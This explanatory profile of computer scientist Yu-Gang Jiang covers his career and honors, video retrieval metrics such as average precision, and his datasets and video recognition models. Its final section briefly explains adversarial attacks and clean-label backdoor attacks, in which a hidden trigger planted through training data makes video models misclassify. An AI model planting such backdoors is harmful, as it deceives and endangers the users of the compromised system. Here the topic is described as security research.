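# Yu-Gang Jiang: from video retrieval research to vice-president of Fudan University

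## Who is Yu-Gang Jiang, and what posts and honors has he held?

Yu-Gang Jiang (姜育刚) is a Chinese computer scientist and a vice-president of Fudan University in Shanghai. He became known for methods and datasets for video recognition, the part of computer vision concerned with identifying what is happening in a video. His official CV, Fudan University's *姜育刚 JIANG, Yugang*, lists his research interests as multimedia information processing, computer vision and "trustworthy general artificial intelligence".

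Readers who follow AI safety mostly know his name from his work on trustworthy AI. His recent papers in dblp, the main computer science bibliography, are listed under *Yu-Gang Jiang 0001*. Many are about how attackers can fool or subvert AI models, and others are about video, image generation and robots. He is the last of 48 authors on *Safety at Scale*, a 2025 survey of more than 200 pages on the safety of large models (models trained on very large data and used for many tasks) and of the agents built on them. The last author in this field is usually the head of a group, so his name on a paper is good evidence that the work has ties to his lab, but much weaker evidence about who designed or ran the experiments.

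The title of his dblp page includes "0001" to distinguish him from another Yugang Jiang, who works on image processing at Beijing Normal University. Their fields are close enough to cause mix-ups.

### From Hong Kong to the leadership of Fudan

Jiang received his doctorate in computer science from City University of Hong Kong in 2010. He also did research at Columbia University in New York before he moved to Shanghai. His CV has no entry for Columbia and lists posts only from 2011, starting with Fudan, but the dataset he is best known for from those years is named Columbia Consumer Video.

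Fudan University lists him in a single entry as a professor in the School of Computer Science from 2011 to the present. A full professorship one year after the doctorate would be unusually fast, and CVs of this kind sometimes give only the current title, even for years spent at a junior rank. The entry is therefore stronger evidence of when he arrived than of his starting rank.

He was dean of the School of Computer Science from 2018 to 2021. The CV lists no administrative post for about the next two years. In December 2023, he became a vice-president of the university and a member of the standing committee of its Communist Party committee. The president of a Chinese public university runs it day to day, but by law works under the leadership of the Party committee. The standing committee, a small group, settles major questions of policy, budget and appointments between the Party committee's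 full meetings. Jiang therefore belongs to both the university's administration and its Party leadership. The CV doesn't list his responsibilities as vice-president, which could be research, teaching, or something else.

In 2025 he took on another deanship, at Fudan's College of Intelligent Robotics and Advanced Manufacturing. As of May 2026 he held this post along with the vice-presidency, the Party seat and the professorship.

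Jiang's video research is relevant to his post as head of a robotics college, because a robot that handles objects has to interpret a stream of camera images. His group, the Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory, which he founded, had already moved in that direction. According to the lab's *About Us* page, its mission is to give machines the ability to learn, perceive and reason as humans do, by drawing knowledge from large amounts of images, video and text. Its older fields are large-scale video recognition, video captioning (writing a sentence that describes a clip), retrieval by language, and trustworthy machine learning. Its call for new researchers now also lists embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot.

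The lab reports that its methods have been used in mobile video search and in systems that look for defects in high-speed railway infrastructure. In 2025, Jiang also co-authored a journal article on a system that finds cracks in the linings of metro tunnels.

Judging by its output, the Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory is large by academic standards. In its news for 2025, the lab reported fifteen papers accepted at ICCV, one of the main computer vision conferences, which took 24% of 11,239 submissions that year, and fourteen at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Jiang still co-authors papers while holding high office. The lab lists him as a co-author of several papers for the 2026 European Conference on Computer Vision, including one on robot manipulation and one on editing text that appears in images.

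The dblp database also lists him as affiliated with the Fudan-Jilian Joint Research Center on Intelligent Video Technology in Shanghai, though this doesn't establish that he directs it.

### Honors and grants

Jiang is a Fellow of the IEEE, the International Association for Pattern Recognition (IAPR) and the China Computer Federation (CCF). The IEEE, a large international society of electrical and electronics engineers, makes at most one in a thousand of its voting members Fellows in any year. The IAPR covers the automatic recognition of structure in images, sound and other data, and the CCF is China's national computing society. All three award the title for a body of work, as judged by other specialists. Jiang's CV lists "IEEE/IAPR/CCF Fellow" without years or citations.

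In December 2025, the Fudan Vision and Learning Laboratory announced that the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the main international society for computer science, had elected Jiang a Distinguished Member for contributions to large-scale video analysis. This grade, one step below ACM Fellow, is for experienced members with significant achievements. The ACM chose 61 people from 16 countries and regions, including eleven from Asia and seven from China. It did not cite Jiang's safety research, though that work made up a good part of what he was publishing by then.

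Two Chinese prizes are more prestigious in China than any of these memberships. The State Natural Science Award is the government's prize for basic research, as opposed to inventions or engineering projects, and it goes to the small team behind a body of findings. Jiang has a second-class award from the 2023 round. The first class goes to one or two projects in a typical year, and in some years to none, so nearly all winners receive the second class.

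Jiang won the Xplorer Prize (科学探索奖) in 2025. The Tencent Foundation, the charitable arm of the Chinese internet company, funds the prize, and scientists run the selection. It is for younger researchers working full-time in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macau, and is meant to support their future work as well as reward their past work. Each winner receives three million yuan over five years and may spend it as they like.

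The remaining awards on the CV are these:

| Year | Award | Kind of work it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Shanghai Science and Technology Progress Award, first class | Applied technology |
| 2022 | Ministry of Education Natural Science Award, first class | Basic research at universities |
| 2022 | National Teaching Achievement Award, second class | Teaching |
| 2019 | Shanghai Youth Science and Technology Outstanding Contribution Award | Achievement by a younger scientist |
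| 2018 | Shanghai Science and Technology Progress Award, first class | Applied technology |

Fudan University says he also led two national research projects. One, from 2020 to 2025, was part of the National Science and Technology Major Project on New Generation Artificial Intelligence, a central government program for AI research. The other, from 2021 to 2025, was part of a national program for developing major scientific instruments, a less usual source of funding for a computer scientist because it pays for building new research equipment as well as for studies.

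### Video retrieval and how researchers score it

The video analysis that the ACM singled out grew from a practical problem. If someone films a birthday party and uploads the clip under the camera's default filename, a search engine that reads only titles and tags won't find it under "birthday". Video retrieval means finding videos in a collection by what they show or sound like, whether or not anyone has described them.

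The standard way to build a labelled dataset is to choose a list of categories ("birthday", "basketball", "dog"), collect several thousand videos, and have people watch each one and mark which categories apply. When many research groups use the same dataset to compare their methods, it becomes a benchmark dataset.

Researchers then divide the videos into a training set and a test set. They give a program the training videos with their labels. The program turns each video into a long list of numbers that describe its colors, shapes, movements and sounds, and learns which patterns in those numbers go with which category. The trained program, called a classifier, can then score how likely a new video is to belong to a category such as "birthday". To test it, researchers give it the test videos without their labels and compare its scores with those labels. They use separate videos for the test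 because a program could do well on the training videos by memorizing them.

Accuracy, the share of videos a classifier gets right, is a poor measure when few of the videos show the event. If 50 of 5,000 test videos show a birthday, a classifier that labels every video "no" is right 99% of the time but finds none of the birthdays.

Retrieval researchers therefore use two other quantities, precision and recall. Precision is the share of returned videos that are relevant, and recall is the share of relevant videos that are returned. If a collection has 100 dog videos and a system returns 40 videos, 30 of which show dogs, the system's precision is 30/40, or 75%, and its recall is 30/100, or 30%. Raising one usually lowers the other. If the system lowers the score at which it accepts a video, it will return more dogs, but usually more cats and foxes too.

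Where to set that cut-off depends on the user. Someone who wants a single clip of a dog cares about precision at the top of the list. An archivist who needs every clip of a certain politician cares about recall. To compare methods without picking a cut-off, researchers have the classifier rank the whole test set from highest score to lowest, and then compute the average precision (AP) of the ranking. They go down the list, note the precision at each rank where a relevant video appears, add up these values, and divide by the total number of relevant videos in the collection. In symbols:

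AP = (1/R) × Σ P(k) × rel(k)

Here R is the number of relevant videos, the sum runs over all ranks k, P(k) is the precision among the first k videos, and rel(k) is 1 if the video at rank k is relevant and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a collection has three relevant videos, and a classifier puts them at ranks 1, 3 and 5.

| Rank | Relevant? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1/1 | 1/3 |
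| 2 | No | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | Yes | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 4 | No | 2/4 | 2/3 |
| 5 | Yes | 3/5 | 3/3 |

Only the rows marked "yes" count, so AP is (1 + 2/3 + 3/5) / 3, or about 0.76. A perfect ranking, with the relevant videos at ranks 1, 2 and 3, would have an AP of 1. If they were at ranks 3, 4 and 5, AP would be about 0.48, although the top five would still contain the same three relevant videos. Unlike plain precision, AP is higher when the relevant videos come first. AP is also lower when the system misses relevant videos. If the collection held a fourth relevant video that the system never returned, the sum would stay the same but the divisor would be 4, and AP would fall from 0.76 to about 0.57.

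Researchers usually report the mean of the AP values over all categories in a benchmark, called the mean average precision (mAP). Every category counts equally, however rare. The more categories a benchmark has, the less an improvement in one of them raises mAP. Raising the AP of one category by 0.20 lifts mAP by 0.01 on Columbia Consumer Video, which has 20 categories, but by less than 0.001 on the dataset Jiang's group later built at Fudan, which has 239. A visible gain in mAP on the larger dataset therefore requires progress on many categories.

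An AP value means little without some idea of how hard the task was. A random ranking has an AP roughly equal to the share of relevant videos. In the collection with 50 birthdays among 5,000 videos, that is about 0.01, so a classifier with an AP of 0.30 is far better than chance. If half the videos were birthdays, the same 0.30 would be worse than a random ranking. mAP figures from different datasets are therefore not comparable, and showing that one method beats another requires running both on the same videos with the same labels.

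The labels also have to be correct. Suppose the video at rank 2 in the worked example did show a birthday, but the person who labelled it missed the cake in the background. With the correct label, there would be four relevant videos, at ranks 1, 2, 3 and 5, and AP would be 0.95 instead of 0.76, so the classifier would have lost almost 0.2 for a correct answer. Careful labelling is slow, dull and expensive, and a group that does it well for thousands of videos can shape what the rest of the field works on.

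## What did he work on in Hong Kong and at Columbia?

During his doctorate, Jiang worked on how a program turns pictures and videos into the numbers that a classifier learns from. He used bag-of-features, a method that other computer vision researchers had adapted a few years earlier from text search, where a program can distinguish a recipe from a match report by counting words and ignoring their order. In *Towards Optimal Bag-of-Features for Object Categorization and Semantic Video Retrieval*, Jiang, Ngo and Yang (2007) tested which design choices make the visual version work well and proposed a better way of counting. Chong-Wah Ngo was in Jiang's department at City University of Hong Kong, and Jun Yang was at Carnegie Mellon University.

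### Bag-of-features and soft weighting

The method starts with a detector, a program that scans an image for small patches that stand out, such as a dark blob on a light wall or the corner of a window. A good detector finds the same patches again when someone photographs the object from closer up or in different light. In the 2007 comparison, each detector found about 750 to 950 patches per image. A second program, SIFT, then describes each patch with 128 numbers, which mainly record the directions in which the brightness changes.

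Hardly any two patches have the same 128 numbers, so counting identical patches would not work. The researchers therefore take a large sample of patches from the training images, and a clustering algorithm sorts them into, say, 1,000 groups of similar patches, called "visual words". One group might consist mostly of wheel spokes and another mostly of grass, but the algorithm forms the groups without human guidance, and many have no obvious meaning. For each new image, the program assigns every patch to the most similar visual word and counts how often each word occurs, which gives a list of 1,000 counts. A classifier then learns from labelled images which counts go with "car" and which with "bicycle".

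The counts don't record where the patches were, so shuffling the patches in a photo of a bicycle would leave the counts the same. SIFT also ignores color. Jiang and his co-authors were surprised that the method did so well without position or color.

Their own contribution, soft weighting, deals with a problem that text search doesn't have. "Cat" and "car" are distinct words even though they look similar, but the border between two visual words is arbitrary because it depends on how the clustering turned out. Suppose a patch has a similarity of 0.80 to word A and 0.78 to word B. Plain counting adds 1 to A and nothing to B. In a slightly darker photo of the same object, the similarities might be 0.78 and 0.80, so the 1 goes to B instead. The two patches then have no counts in common, although they show the same thing.

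Soft weighting divides each patch among its four nearest words. The nearest word gets the full similarity, the second gets half of its similarity, the third a quarter and the fourth an eighth. In symbols, the weight of word k in an image is

t(k) = Σ sim(j, k) / 2^(i − 1)

where the sum runs over every patch j that has word k among its four nearest, and i is the rank of word k for that patch. For the patch between A and B, the two ways of counting give these numbers:

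| Photo | Plain: A | Plain: B | Soft: A | Soft: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| Darker | 0 | 1 | 0.39 | 0.80 |

The border still matters, because the halving favors whichever word comes first, but crossing it now changes the numbers much less.

The larger of their two tests used news footage from TRECVID, the annual video retrieval evaluation held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The task was to find 20 categories, such as "desert" and "explosion", among 79,484 shots. Soft weighting raised the mean AP (which NIST estimates from a sample of labels) from 0.088 to 0.110 with a vocabulary of 500 visual words, and from 0.090 to 0.111 with 10,000, so soft weighting with 500 words beat plain counting with 10,000. The other test used a small set of photographs of cars, bicycles, motorbikes and people. All the methods were right more than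 90% of the time on these, so the gains were slight, and with 500 words an older weighting scheme did a little better.

The choice of classifier mattered even more than the counting. A support vector machine, the usual classifier at the time, needs a rule for measuring how similar two lists of counts are. With plain counting on the news footage, the mean AP was 0.041 with the simplest rule and 0.083 with the one Jiang and his co-authors recommended.

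When they added color and texture, the mean AP reached 0.158. The three best teams in the 2006 evaluation had scored 0.159, 0.177 and 0.199, some with far more elaborate systems. The comparison slightly favors the 2007 method, because those teams had to submit their results before anyone had scored them.

Jiang kept working on visual words for several years. In *Visual word proximity and linguistics for semantic video indexing and near-duplicate retrieval* (2008), Jiang and Ngo studied how visual words relate to each other. *Representations of Keypoint-Based Semantic Concept Detection* (2010), a longer study by Jiang, Yang and colleagues, tested further choices, including whether to keep some record of where the patches were.

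### Columbia and the TRECVID 2010 competition

By 2010 Jiang was at Columbia University, in Shih-Fu Chang's Digital Video and Multimedia Lab. He and Chang had published together in 2009. That year the lab also released a set of detectors, which Columbia's *DVMM Demos and Downloads* describes as a fusion of the lab's own detectors for 374 concepts with VIREO374, the set from Ngo's group in Hong Kong.

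In 2010 TRECVID introduced a new task, multimedia event detection. The three events were making a cake, assembling a shelter and batting in a run in baseball. According to NIST's *TRECVID Multimedia Event Detection 2010 Evaluation*, teams received 1,746 web clips for developing their systems, with about 50 examples of each event, and then had to find the events in 1,742 new clips. They could use the picture and the sound, but no titles, tags or other human-written text. Events are harder to recognize than objects because a single frame often doesn't show which event is happening, since a cake on a table could also be part of a birthday party.

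Jiang, Zeng and colleagues (2010), in *Columbia-UCF TRECVID2010 Multimedia Event Detection*, described the joint entry from Columbia and the University of Central Florida. It combined three kinds of features:

- SIFT patches from still frames, one frame every two seconds.
- Space-time patches (STIP), which capture places where the image changes over time as well as across the frame, such as a swinging bat.
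- A standard description of sound (MFCC), computed over windows of 32 milliseconds.

The system turned all three into bags of "words", with the soft weighting from 2007, so a clip had audio words as well as visual ones. It trained a separate classifier on each kind of feature and averaged the three scores. On a validation set taken from the development clips, the average precision was as follows:

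| Features | Batting a run in | Mean of three events |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.692 | 0.404 |
| Still frames | 0.787 | 0.512 |
| Space-time patches | 0.719 | 0.554 |
| Both visual features | 0.796 | 0.593 |
| All three | 0.873 | 0.633 |

For baseball, still frames worked better than motion, probably because a baseball field looks much the same from one video to the next. Sound was the weakest feature on its own, but adding it helped with all three events.

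NIST scored the official results with an error measure called cost, where lower is better. *Multimedia Event Detection Task* (Antonishek, Fiscus and colleagues, 2010) gives values that make the score roughly the share of events missed plus 12.5 times the share of other clips wrongly flagged, so a system that flags nothing scores 1. The simple average of three classifiers had a mean score of 0.586, and the team's best version reached 0.565. A system could get 0.565 by, for example, missing 44% of the events and wrongly flagging 1% of the other clips, or about 17 of them. NIST computed these scores at the cut-off that suited each system best, so they are best cases.

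The additions to the basic system contributed little. Matching two clips frame by frame helped with cakes and shelters but not with baseball. Adding 21 detectors for things like kitchens, cheering and baseball fields, on the theory that a clip with a baseball field is more likely to show a run, lowered the basic system's cost score only from 0.586 to 0.579. A special detector for batters didn't help at all.

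Still, the entry came first, and all six of the team's versions scored better than every other submission, as Ellis, Chang and colleagues (2011) reported in *Joint Audio-Visual Signatures for Web Video Analysis*. NIST called the task a pilot, and only seven teams entered, with 45 submissions between them. Jiang was on two of those teams. *IBM Research & Columbia University Multimedia Event Detection System* (Natsev, Hill and colleagues, 2010) lists him, Chang and the Columbia audio researcher Dan Ellis as members of IBM's team too. The win is good evidence for combining sound with vision, but the test covered only three events, with fewer than 50 examples of each, so it doesn't establish how well the system would do on other events.

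### Columbia Consumer Video

Fifty examples per event is not much to learn from, and the other datasets of the time had their own problems. Some showed actors performing single actions in front of plain backgrounds, and others consisted of clips from Hollywood films. Kodak had collected 1,358 home videos from about 100 customers, but many of the picnics, for example, took place at the same spot, so a classifier could learn to recognize the spot instead of the picnic.

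Jiang, Ye and colleagues (2011), in *Consumer Video Understanding*, released a much larger collection, Columbia Consumer Video (CCV). They wanted unedited home videos, which have their original sound and very little text, with an average of 2.5 tags against nine for YouTube videos in general. Many digital cameras give every video a filename that starts with "MVI", and people who upload without editing often leave it there. So the team searched YouTube for "MVI" together with each category name, as in "MVI and parade", and almost everything that came back was home video. The collection has 9,317 videos totalling 210 hours, an average of about 80 seconds each.

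The 20 categories came from an earlier list of more than 100, which Kodak and Columbia had based on studies of what consumers film. The team split "wedding" into ceremony, reception and dance because weddings as a whole look too varied. It also dropped very specific categories such as "three people". The categories range in size from 224 videos for wedding ceremony to 806 for music performance.

The search found home videos but didn't reliably identify what they showed, so people had to label them. The team hired 60 annotators in the United States through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and four of them labelled each video. Ellis and his colleagues listed a price of $0.02 on their slide about the task. If that was the pay per video, labelling the whole collection four times cost about $750 before fees. The annotators spent an average of 22 seconds on each video,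 so they usually didn't watch to the end.

To check the labels' quality, the team carefully labelled 896 of the videos themselves and treated their own answers as correct. Against these answers, the individual annotators had a precision of 77.4% and a recall of 79.9%. The team then accepted a label only if at least two of the four annotators had chosen it, which raised precision to 83% and recall to 90%. Requiring three or four votes would have raised precision further but missed more videos.

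For six categories with a precision below 80%, the authors went through the accepted videos and removed the wrong ones. This took several hours and raised the precision to about 94%, but it could not recover videos that the vote had missed. The 90% recall is probably somewhat too high, because the authors drew their sample from videos that at least one annotator had picked for a category. A parade video that all four annotators overlooked was unlikely to be in the sample.

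### How well machines and people recognized the videos

Jiang and his co-authors trained classifiers on half of CCV and tested them on the other half, with nearly the same system that had won at TRECVID. These are the results, with mAP as a percentage:

| Features | mAP |
|---|---|
| Chance level | 4.2% |
| Sound | 28.3% |
| Still frames | 52.3% |
| Both visual features | 55.1% |
| Both visual features and sound | 59.5% |

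Adding sound improved the result in almost every category. The AP rose by 26% for dogs and 33% for birds over visual features alone. Dogs and birds move about and can be small in the picture, but a bark or a song is easy to pick out. The AP was highest for ice skating, at 82.1%, and lowest for wedding reception, at 31.6%.

This was a strong system for 2011. It relied on features that engineers had designed by hand, and it combined picture and sound only at the end, by averaging scores. Jiang and colleagues suggested that future systems should learn from the two together.

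They also compared the machine's precision with that of the paid annotators, at equal recall, on the 896 videos they had labelled themselves. When both found 59% of the relevant videos, the machine's precision was close to the annotators' in several categories, but at 90% it was far lower. The machine classified typical examples with high confidence and was usually right, but finding the unusual ones meant accepting many wrong videos too.

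The gap varied widely between categories. For "cat", the annotators scored 93.5% and the machine 46.8%. For "wedding dance", the scores were 93.3% and 92.9%. The paper doesn't specify the measure, but it is probably precision at the lower recall, because the machine was far behind at the higher recall.

A cat can curl up, stretch or hide behind a sofa, in any room, and it often makes no sound. The machine regularly confused cats with dogs. Wedding dances tend to have similar halls, clothes and music, and the authors found that the machine did best when a category had a distinctive background or sound. It may therefore have recognized the party more than the dancing, so a near-tie on wedding dances is weak evidence that it could recognize what people were doing.

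The results for people have limits too. The annotators hurried through the clips for very little money, so their results don't show the best that a person can do. The authors also wrote the category definitions and the reference answers, so when an annotator called something a "non-music performance" and the authors called it a "wedding dance", the annotator was marked wrong. The authors acknowledged that confusion about their definitions probably caused some of these errors. Labels from a second, independent group would have shown how much of the gap between annotators and authors was only disagreement.

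The twenty categories also cover only a tiny part of what people film, and all the videos came from one website through one kind of search. Searching for "MVI" missed videos from cameras with other naming schemes and videos whose owners had renamed the files. Each search also included a word like "parade", so videos with no description, which need automatic recognition the most, were probably underrepresented.

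The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation helped fund both the TRECVID entry and CCV, and Kodak contributed to the dataset. Besides video search, the authors named intelligence analysis of openly available material as a possible use.

Jiang moved to Fudan the year CCV came out and kept working with both of his earlier groups. His coauthors on Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2012) included Ngo in Hong Kong, Chang at Columbia and two of his new colleagues in Shanghai.

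## What did his group at Fudan add to video recognition?

In 2015, Jiang's group at Fudan and Shih-Fu Chang at Columbia released a much larger successor to CCV, the Fudan-Columbia Video Dataset (FCVID). It has ten times as many videos and twelve times as many categories:

| | CCV (2011) | FCVID (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Videos | 9,317 | 91,223 |
| Categories | 20 | 239 |
| Total length | 210 hours | 4,232 hours |
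| Average video | about 80 seconds | 167 seconds |

FCVID covers more categories than CCV but doesn't have more videos per category. Dividing the number of videos by the number of categories gives about 380 for FCVID and about 470 for CCV, though this ignores videos that belong to several categories or none.

To choose the categories, the team surveyed users, looked at how YouTube and Vimeo organize their videos, and browsed a large number of clips. According to Fudan University's *FCVID*, each category had to be useful in practical applications, help cover what people actually record, and be feasible, meaning that programs would probably learn to recognize it within several years and that there were enough videos to train them. The categories include "tailgate party", "making cake", "panda" and "beach". They fall into eleven groups: art, beauty and fashion, cooking and health, DIY, education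 and technology, everyday life, leisure and tricks, music, nature, sports, and travel.

The feasibility test makes sense for a benchmark, because a category that no method can recognize doesn't help compare them. But it excludes some of the hardest material, so scores on FCVID are probably higher than the same methods would get on web videos in general. In *Categorizing Big Video Data on the Web*, Jiang expected results on web-scale data to be "much worse" than on the benchmarks of the time.

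People labelled all the videos by hand, with several annotators to reduce the effect of any one person's judgment. The year before, Google researchers had released a larger dataset, Sports-1M, with a million videos in 487 categories. It covers only sports, and a program produced its labels from the text users had written about their videos.

To get FCVID, researchers fill in an agreement form and email it to Zuxuan Wu, Jiang's colleague at Fudan, and the group decides whether to send download instructions. The package contains the videos, the labels, a standard split into training and test sets, the surrounding text, and several sets of features that the group has already computed. With these features, other groups can compare classifiers on identical inputs without first processing 4,232 hours of video.

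### A network that learns what goes together

The 2011 system for CCV trained separate classifiers on picture and sound and averaged their scores. In *Exploiting Feature and Class Relationships in Video Categorization* (2015), Jiang, Wu and colleagues instead trained one neural network on all the features together. The paper also introduced FCVID, and its final journal version appeared in 2018.

A neural network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes on the result. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the labels. This network takes in features that describe still frames, motion and sound. The still-frame features come from another network, which other researchers had trained on 1.2 million photographs. The motion features follow small patches of the picture from frame to frame.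 The network transforms each type of feature separately, merges them in a "fusion layer" of 256 units, and then gives a score for each category.

The new part was a set of penalties that push the network to learn which features support each other and which categories are alike. Training minimizes this sum:

E + (λ₁/2) Σ‖W‖² + (λ₂/2) tr(F Ψ⁻¹ Fᵀ) + (λ₃/2) tr(C Ω⁻¹ Cᵀ)

The terms are:

- E is the error on the training videos, that is, how far the network's scores are from the labels.
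- Σ‖W‖² is the sum of the squares of the network's weights. Keeping it small makes it harder for the network to memorize the training videos.
- F holds the weights that lead into the fusion layer, with one column for each type of feature. Ψ is a table of how strongly each type is related to each other type.
- C holds the weights that lead into the final layer, with one column for each category. Ω is the same kind of table for categories, so for FCVID it has 239 rows and 239 columns.
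- tr, the trace, is the sum of the numbers on a matrix's diagonal, and the three λs set how much each penalty counts.

Ψ and Ω must each have a trace of 1. Otherwise, training could shrink the last two penalties almost to zero by scaling up the tables. The tables must also be positive semidefinite, which keeps these penalties from going below zero.

A small example shows how the last penalty works. Suppose there are only two categories, "marathon" and "marching band", and the squared weights of each add up to 1. Both diagonal entries of Ω are 0.5, and the entry linking the two categories is either 0 (no relationship) or 0.25 (some similarity). Before multiplication by λ₃/2, the penalty is:

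| Weights of the two categories | Link of 0 | Link of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 4 | 2.67 |
| Unrelated | 4 | 5.33 |

Once Ω links the marathon and marching band categories, training penalizes similar weights less and unrelated weights more. Videos of marathons then also help the network learn to recognize marching bands, which is useful when there are few examples of either.

Training fills in the tables automatically. It starts with no relationships, then repeatedly adjusts the weights and computes new tables from them. The table for the categories is Ω = (CᵀC)^½ / tr((CᵀC)^½), and Ψ is computed from F in the same way.

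This is somewhat circular, since the tables come from the weights and then influence them. The authors therefore ran a check with Ω fixed so that the network treated every category as independent. mAP fell by 3.0 points on FCVID and 0.8 on CCV, which is good evidence that the learned relationships help.

The network grouped "marathon" with "marching band", which seldom appear in the same video but look and sound similar. Jiang's 2012 method with Ngo and Chang counted how often categories occur together, so it would tend to miss such pairs. On FCVID, the older method reached 72.8%, while the new network with only the category penalty reached 74.4%.

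These are the main results, as mAP:

| Method | CCV | FCVID |
|---|---|---|
| Sound only | 25.9% | 26.1% |
| Motion only | 60.8% | 62.8% |
| Still frames only | 66.1% | 63.8% |
| Same network without the new penalties | 71.6% | 72.1% |
| Best support vector machine | 71.7% | 75.2% |
| Feature penalty only | 72.9% | 75.4% |
| Both penalties | 73.5% | 76.0% |

The penalties added 1.9 points on CCV and 3.9 on FCVID. But the plain network was a weak baseline on FCVID. A support vector machine, an older kind of classifier, beat it by 3.1 points, and the new method beat the support vector machine by only 0.8. The researchers also used no separate validation set and chose slightly different penalty settings for different datasets. If they picked those settings by looking at test scores, the 0.8-point lead could be partly luck.

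On CCV, 73.5% was the best published result at the time and far above the 59.5% of 2011. Most of that progress came from better features. The still-frame features alone scored 66.1%, more than the whole 2011 system, which combined pictures, motion and sound. On Hollywood2, a set of film clips showing 12 human actions, the penalties raised the mAP from 64.2% to 66.9%, but other groups had reached almost 74%.

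Without the new penalties, deepening the network from four layers to eight lowered its mAP on FCVID from 72.1% to 62.7%. The authors blamed a shortage of training data, and Jiang wrote in his overview that even 91,000 videos were "still too few" for deep learning, at a time when the largest image dataset had over 14 million labelled pictures. The network's sigmoid units may also have contributed, because they are known to make deep networks hard to train.

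### Recognizing an event in two seconds

Accurate systems of the time were extremely slow. In *Super Fast Event Recognition in Internet Videos*, Jiang, Dai and colleagues (2015) started from a system much like the 2010 TRECVID winner, with the patch-tracking motion features added, and looked for parts they could remove or replace.

Jiang's group dropped all the motion features because computing them requires processing every frame. They replaced the SIFT patches with features from an image-recognition network, which took 3% of the time. They also switched to a faster way of assigning sounds to "words" and to an approximate classifier 50 to 100 times faster than the exact version.

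Then they tested how much of each video the system needed. Sixteen frames, spread evenly over the video, worked almost as well as one frame every two seconds. Sixteen consecutive frames did worse, since neighboring frames are nearly the same. But using only part of the soundtrack always lowered overall accuracy, so they kept all of it. A few categories, such as "waterfall", were exceptions because they sound much the same throughout.

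The final system checked a two-minute video for 20 categories in 1.78 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer. That was 2,350 times faster than the full baseline, which would take about 70 minutes. At these speeds, checking all of FCVID this way would take roughly 17 years with the baseline and less than three days with the fast system.

The fast system had a higher mAP than the baseline, both on CCV and on a new set of 3,808 YouTube videos. The patch-tracking features it left out had helped the old system, raising its mAP on CCV from 0.595 to 0.669, but the new image features were so much better that the fast system could do without them. The authors limited their claim to consumer videos, which are short and usually show one thing throughout, while a film changes too much for sixteen frames to represent it.

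### The THUMOS challenges

If sixteen still frames are enough to identify most events, a program can score well on these datasets while ignoring movement. THUMOS, a series of contests in recognizing human actions, came to address this problem. Jiang helped organize the contests and co-wrote their main description, *The THUMOS Challenge on Action Recognition for Videos "in the Wild"* (Idrees, Zamir and colleagues, 2016). They ran from 2013 to 2015, and the first drew 17 teams, according to *Review of Action Recognition and Detection Methods* (2016). In 2013, teams had to recognize 101 actions in clips already cut to show only the action. From 2014, the organizers used uncut videos and added "background" videos with the right setting but no action, such as a piano that nobody is playing. In a second task, teams had to find when each of 20 actions began and ended.

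### From fixed categories to questions in plain language

A classifier trained on FCVID can only choose among 239 categories. In his overview, Jiang predicted that progress would require a new kind of network for video and far more labelled data. His group replaced fixed-list classifiers mostly with large models adapted to video. An early step was Open-VCLIP, a 2023 paper on Fudan University's list of the lab's publications. It adapts a model that matches images with written descriptions so that the model can recognize video categories outside a fixed list.

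The group's newer systems are video language models. They convert frames into tokens, the units in which a language model processes text, so a user can ask about a video in ordinary words. *INST-IT* (Peng, Meng et al., 2024), which Jiang co-authored, trains such models to track individual people and objects by marking them in the frames. *FluxMem* (Xie, He et al., 2026), a paper from the lab that Jiang did not co-author, gives these models a compressed memory for video that is still coming in.

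*SAMA* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), on which Jiang is the last author, presents a model that can hold a conversation about a particular person or object in a video and outline it in the picture. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the 172,296 questions and answers and 67,005 descriptions for the training data, work that paid annotators or the researchers themselves would once have done.

On MeViS, an established test of outlining objects from a description of their movement, the larger version of SAMA scored 53.7, against 51.5 for the model it was built on. The score combines how well the predicted area overlaps the correct one with how accurate its edges are. The new training data may not explain the gain, because a smaller version trained without it scored slightly higher on another part of MeViS, 56.0 against 55.4. SAMA scored lower than the model it was built on in Video-MME, a test of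 general questions about videos, with 51.8 against 54.3.

*VideoLoom* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined finding when something happens in a video with finding where in the frame it happens. The paper appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, and comes from the team of Zuxuan Wu, who worked on FCVID. Jiang is not an author. The model takes up to 128 frames in low detail, to follow what happens over time, and five in high detail, to locate people precisely. A typical question is where a swimmer is when she comes up for air after a dive. To answer it, the model has to find the right seconds and then outline the swimmer in them.

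On 456 such questions, VideoLoom scored 49.1 out of 100, against 33.7 for a combination of two existing models, one that finds the moment and one that draws the outline. The team created this test with nearly the same automatic process that produced some of VideoLoom's training data, which probably favors VideoLoom. On Charades-STA, an older test of finding the moment that matches a description, VideoLoom got 48.3% right under a strict standard. A specialized model trained on much more data of this kind got 56.9%.

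The team also tried a smaller version of VideoLoom with only the five detailed frames. It scored 17.7% on Charades-STA, compared with 43.0% with both sets of frames. A handful of frames may be enough to name an event, as in the 2015 work, but not to find when it happens.

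## How did he come to work on AI safety, and what does he say about it?

In 2019, Jiang co-wrote *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* with Xingjun Ma and others, about how attackers can fool the video models that his group was helping to improve. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. For example, a person still sees someone skiing in the altered clip, but the model labels it "punching". In a black-box attack, the attacker can't look inside the model.

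He may have started somewhat earlier, but either way he was working on attacks years before the boom in large-model safety research that followed ChatGPT's release.

### Backdoors in video models

In *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) presented what they believed was the first backdoor attack on video. Jiang and Ma were the corresponding authors. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that someone plants in a model, usually through its training data. The model works normally until the trigger appears, such as a small patch in the corner of the picture, and then gives the answer the attacker wants. Ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor because their videos don't contain the trigger.

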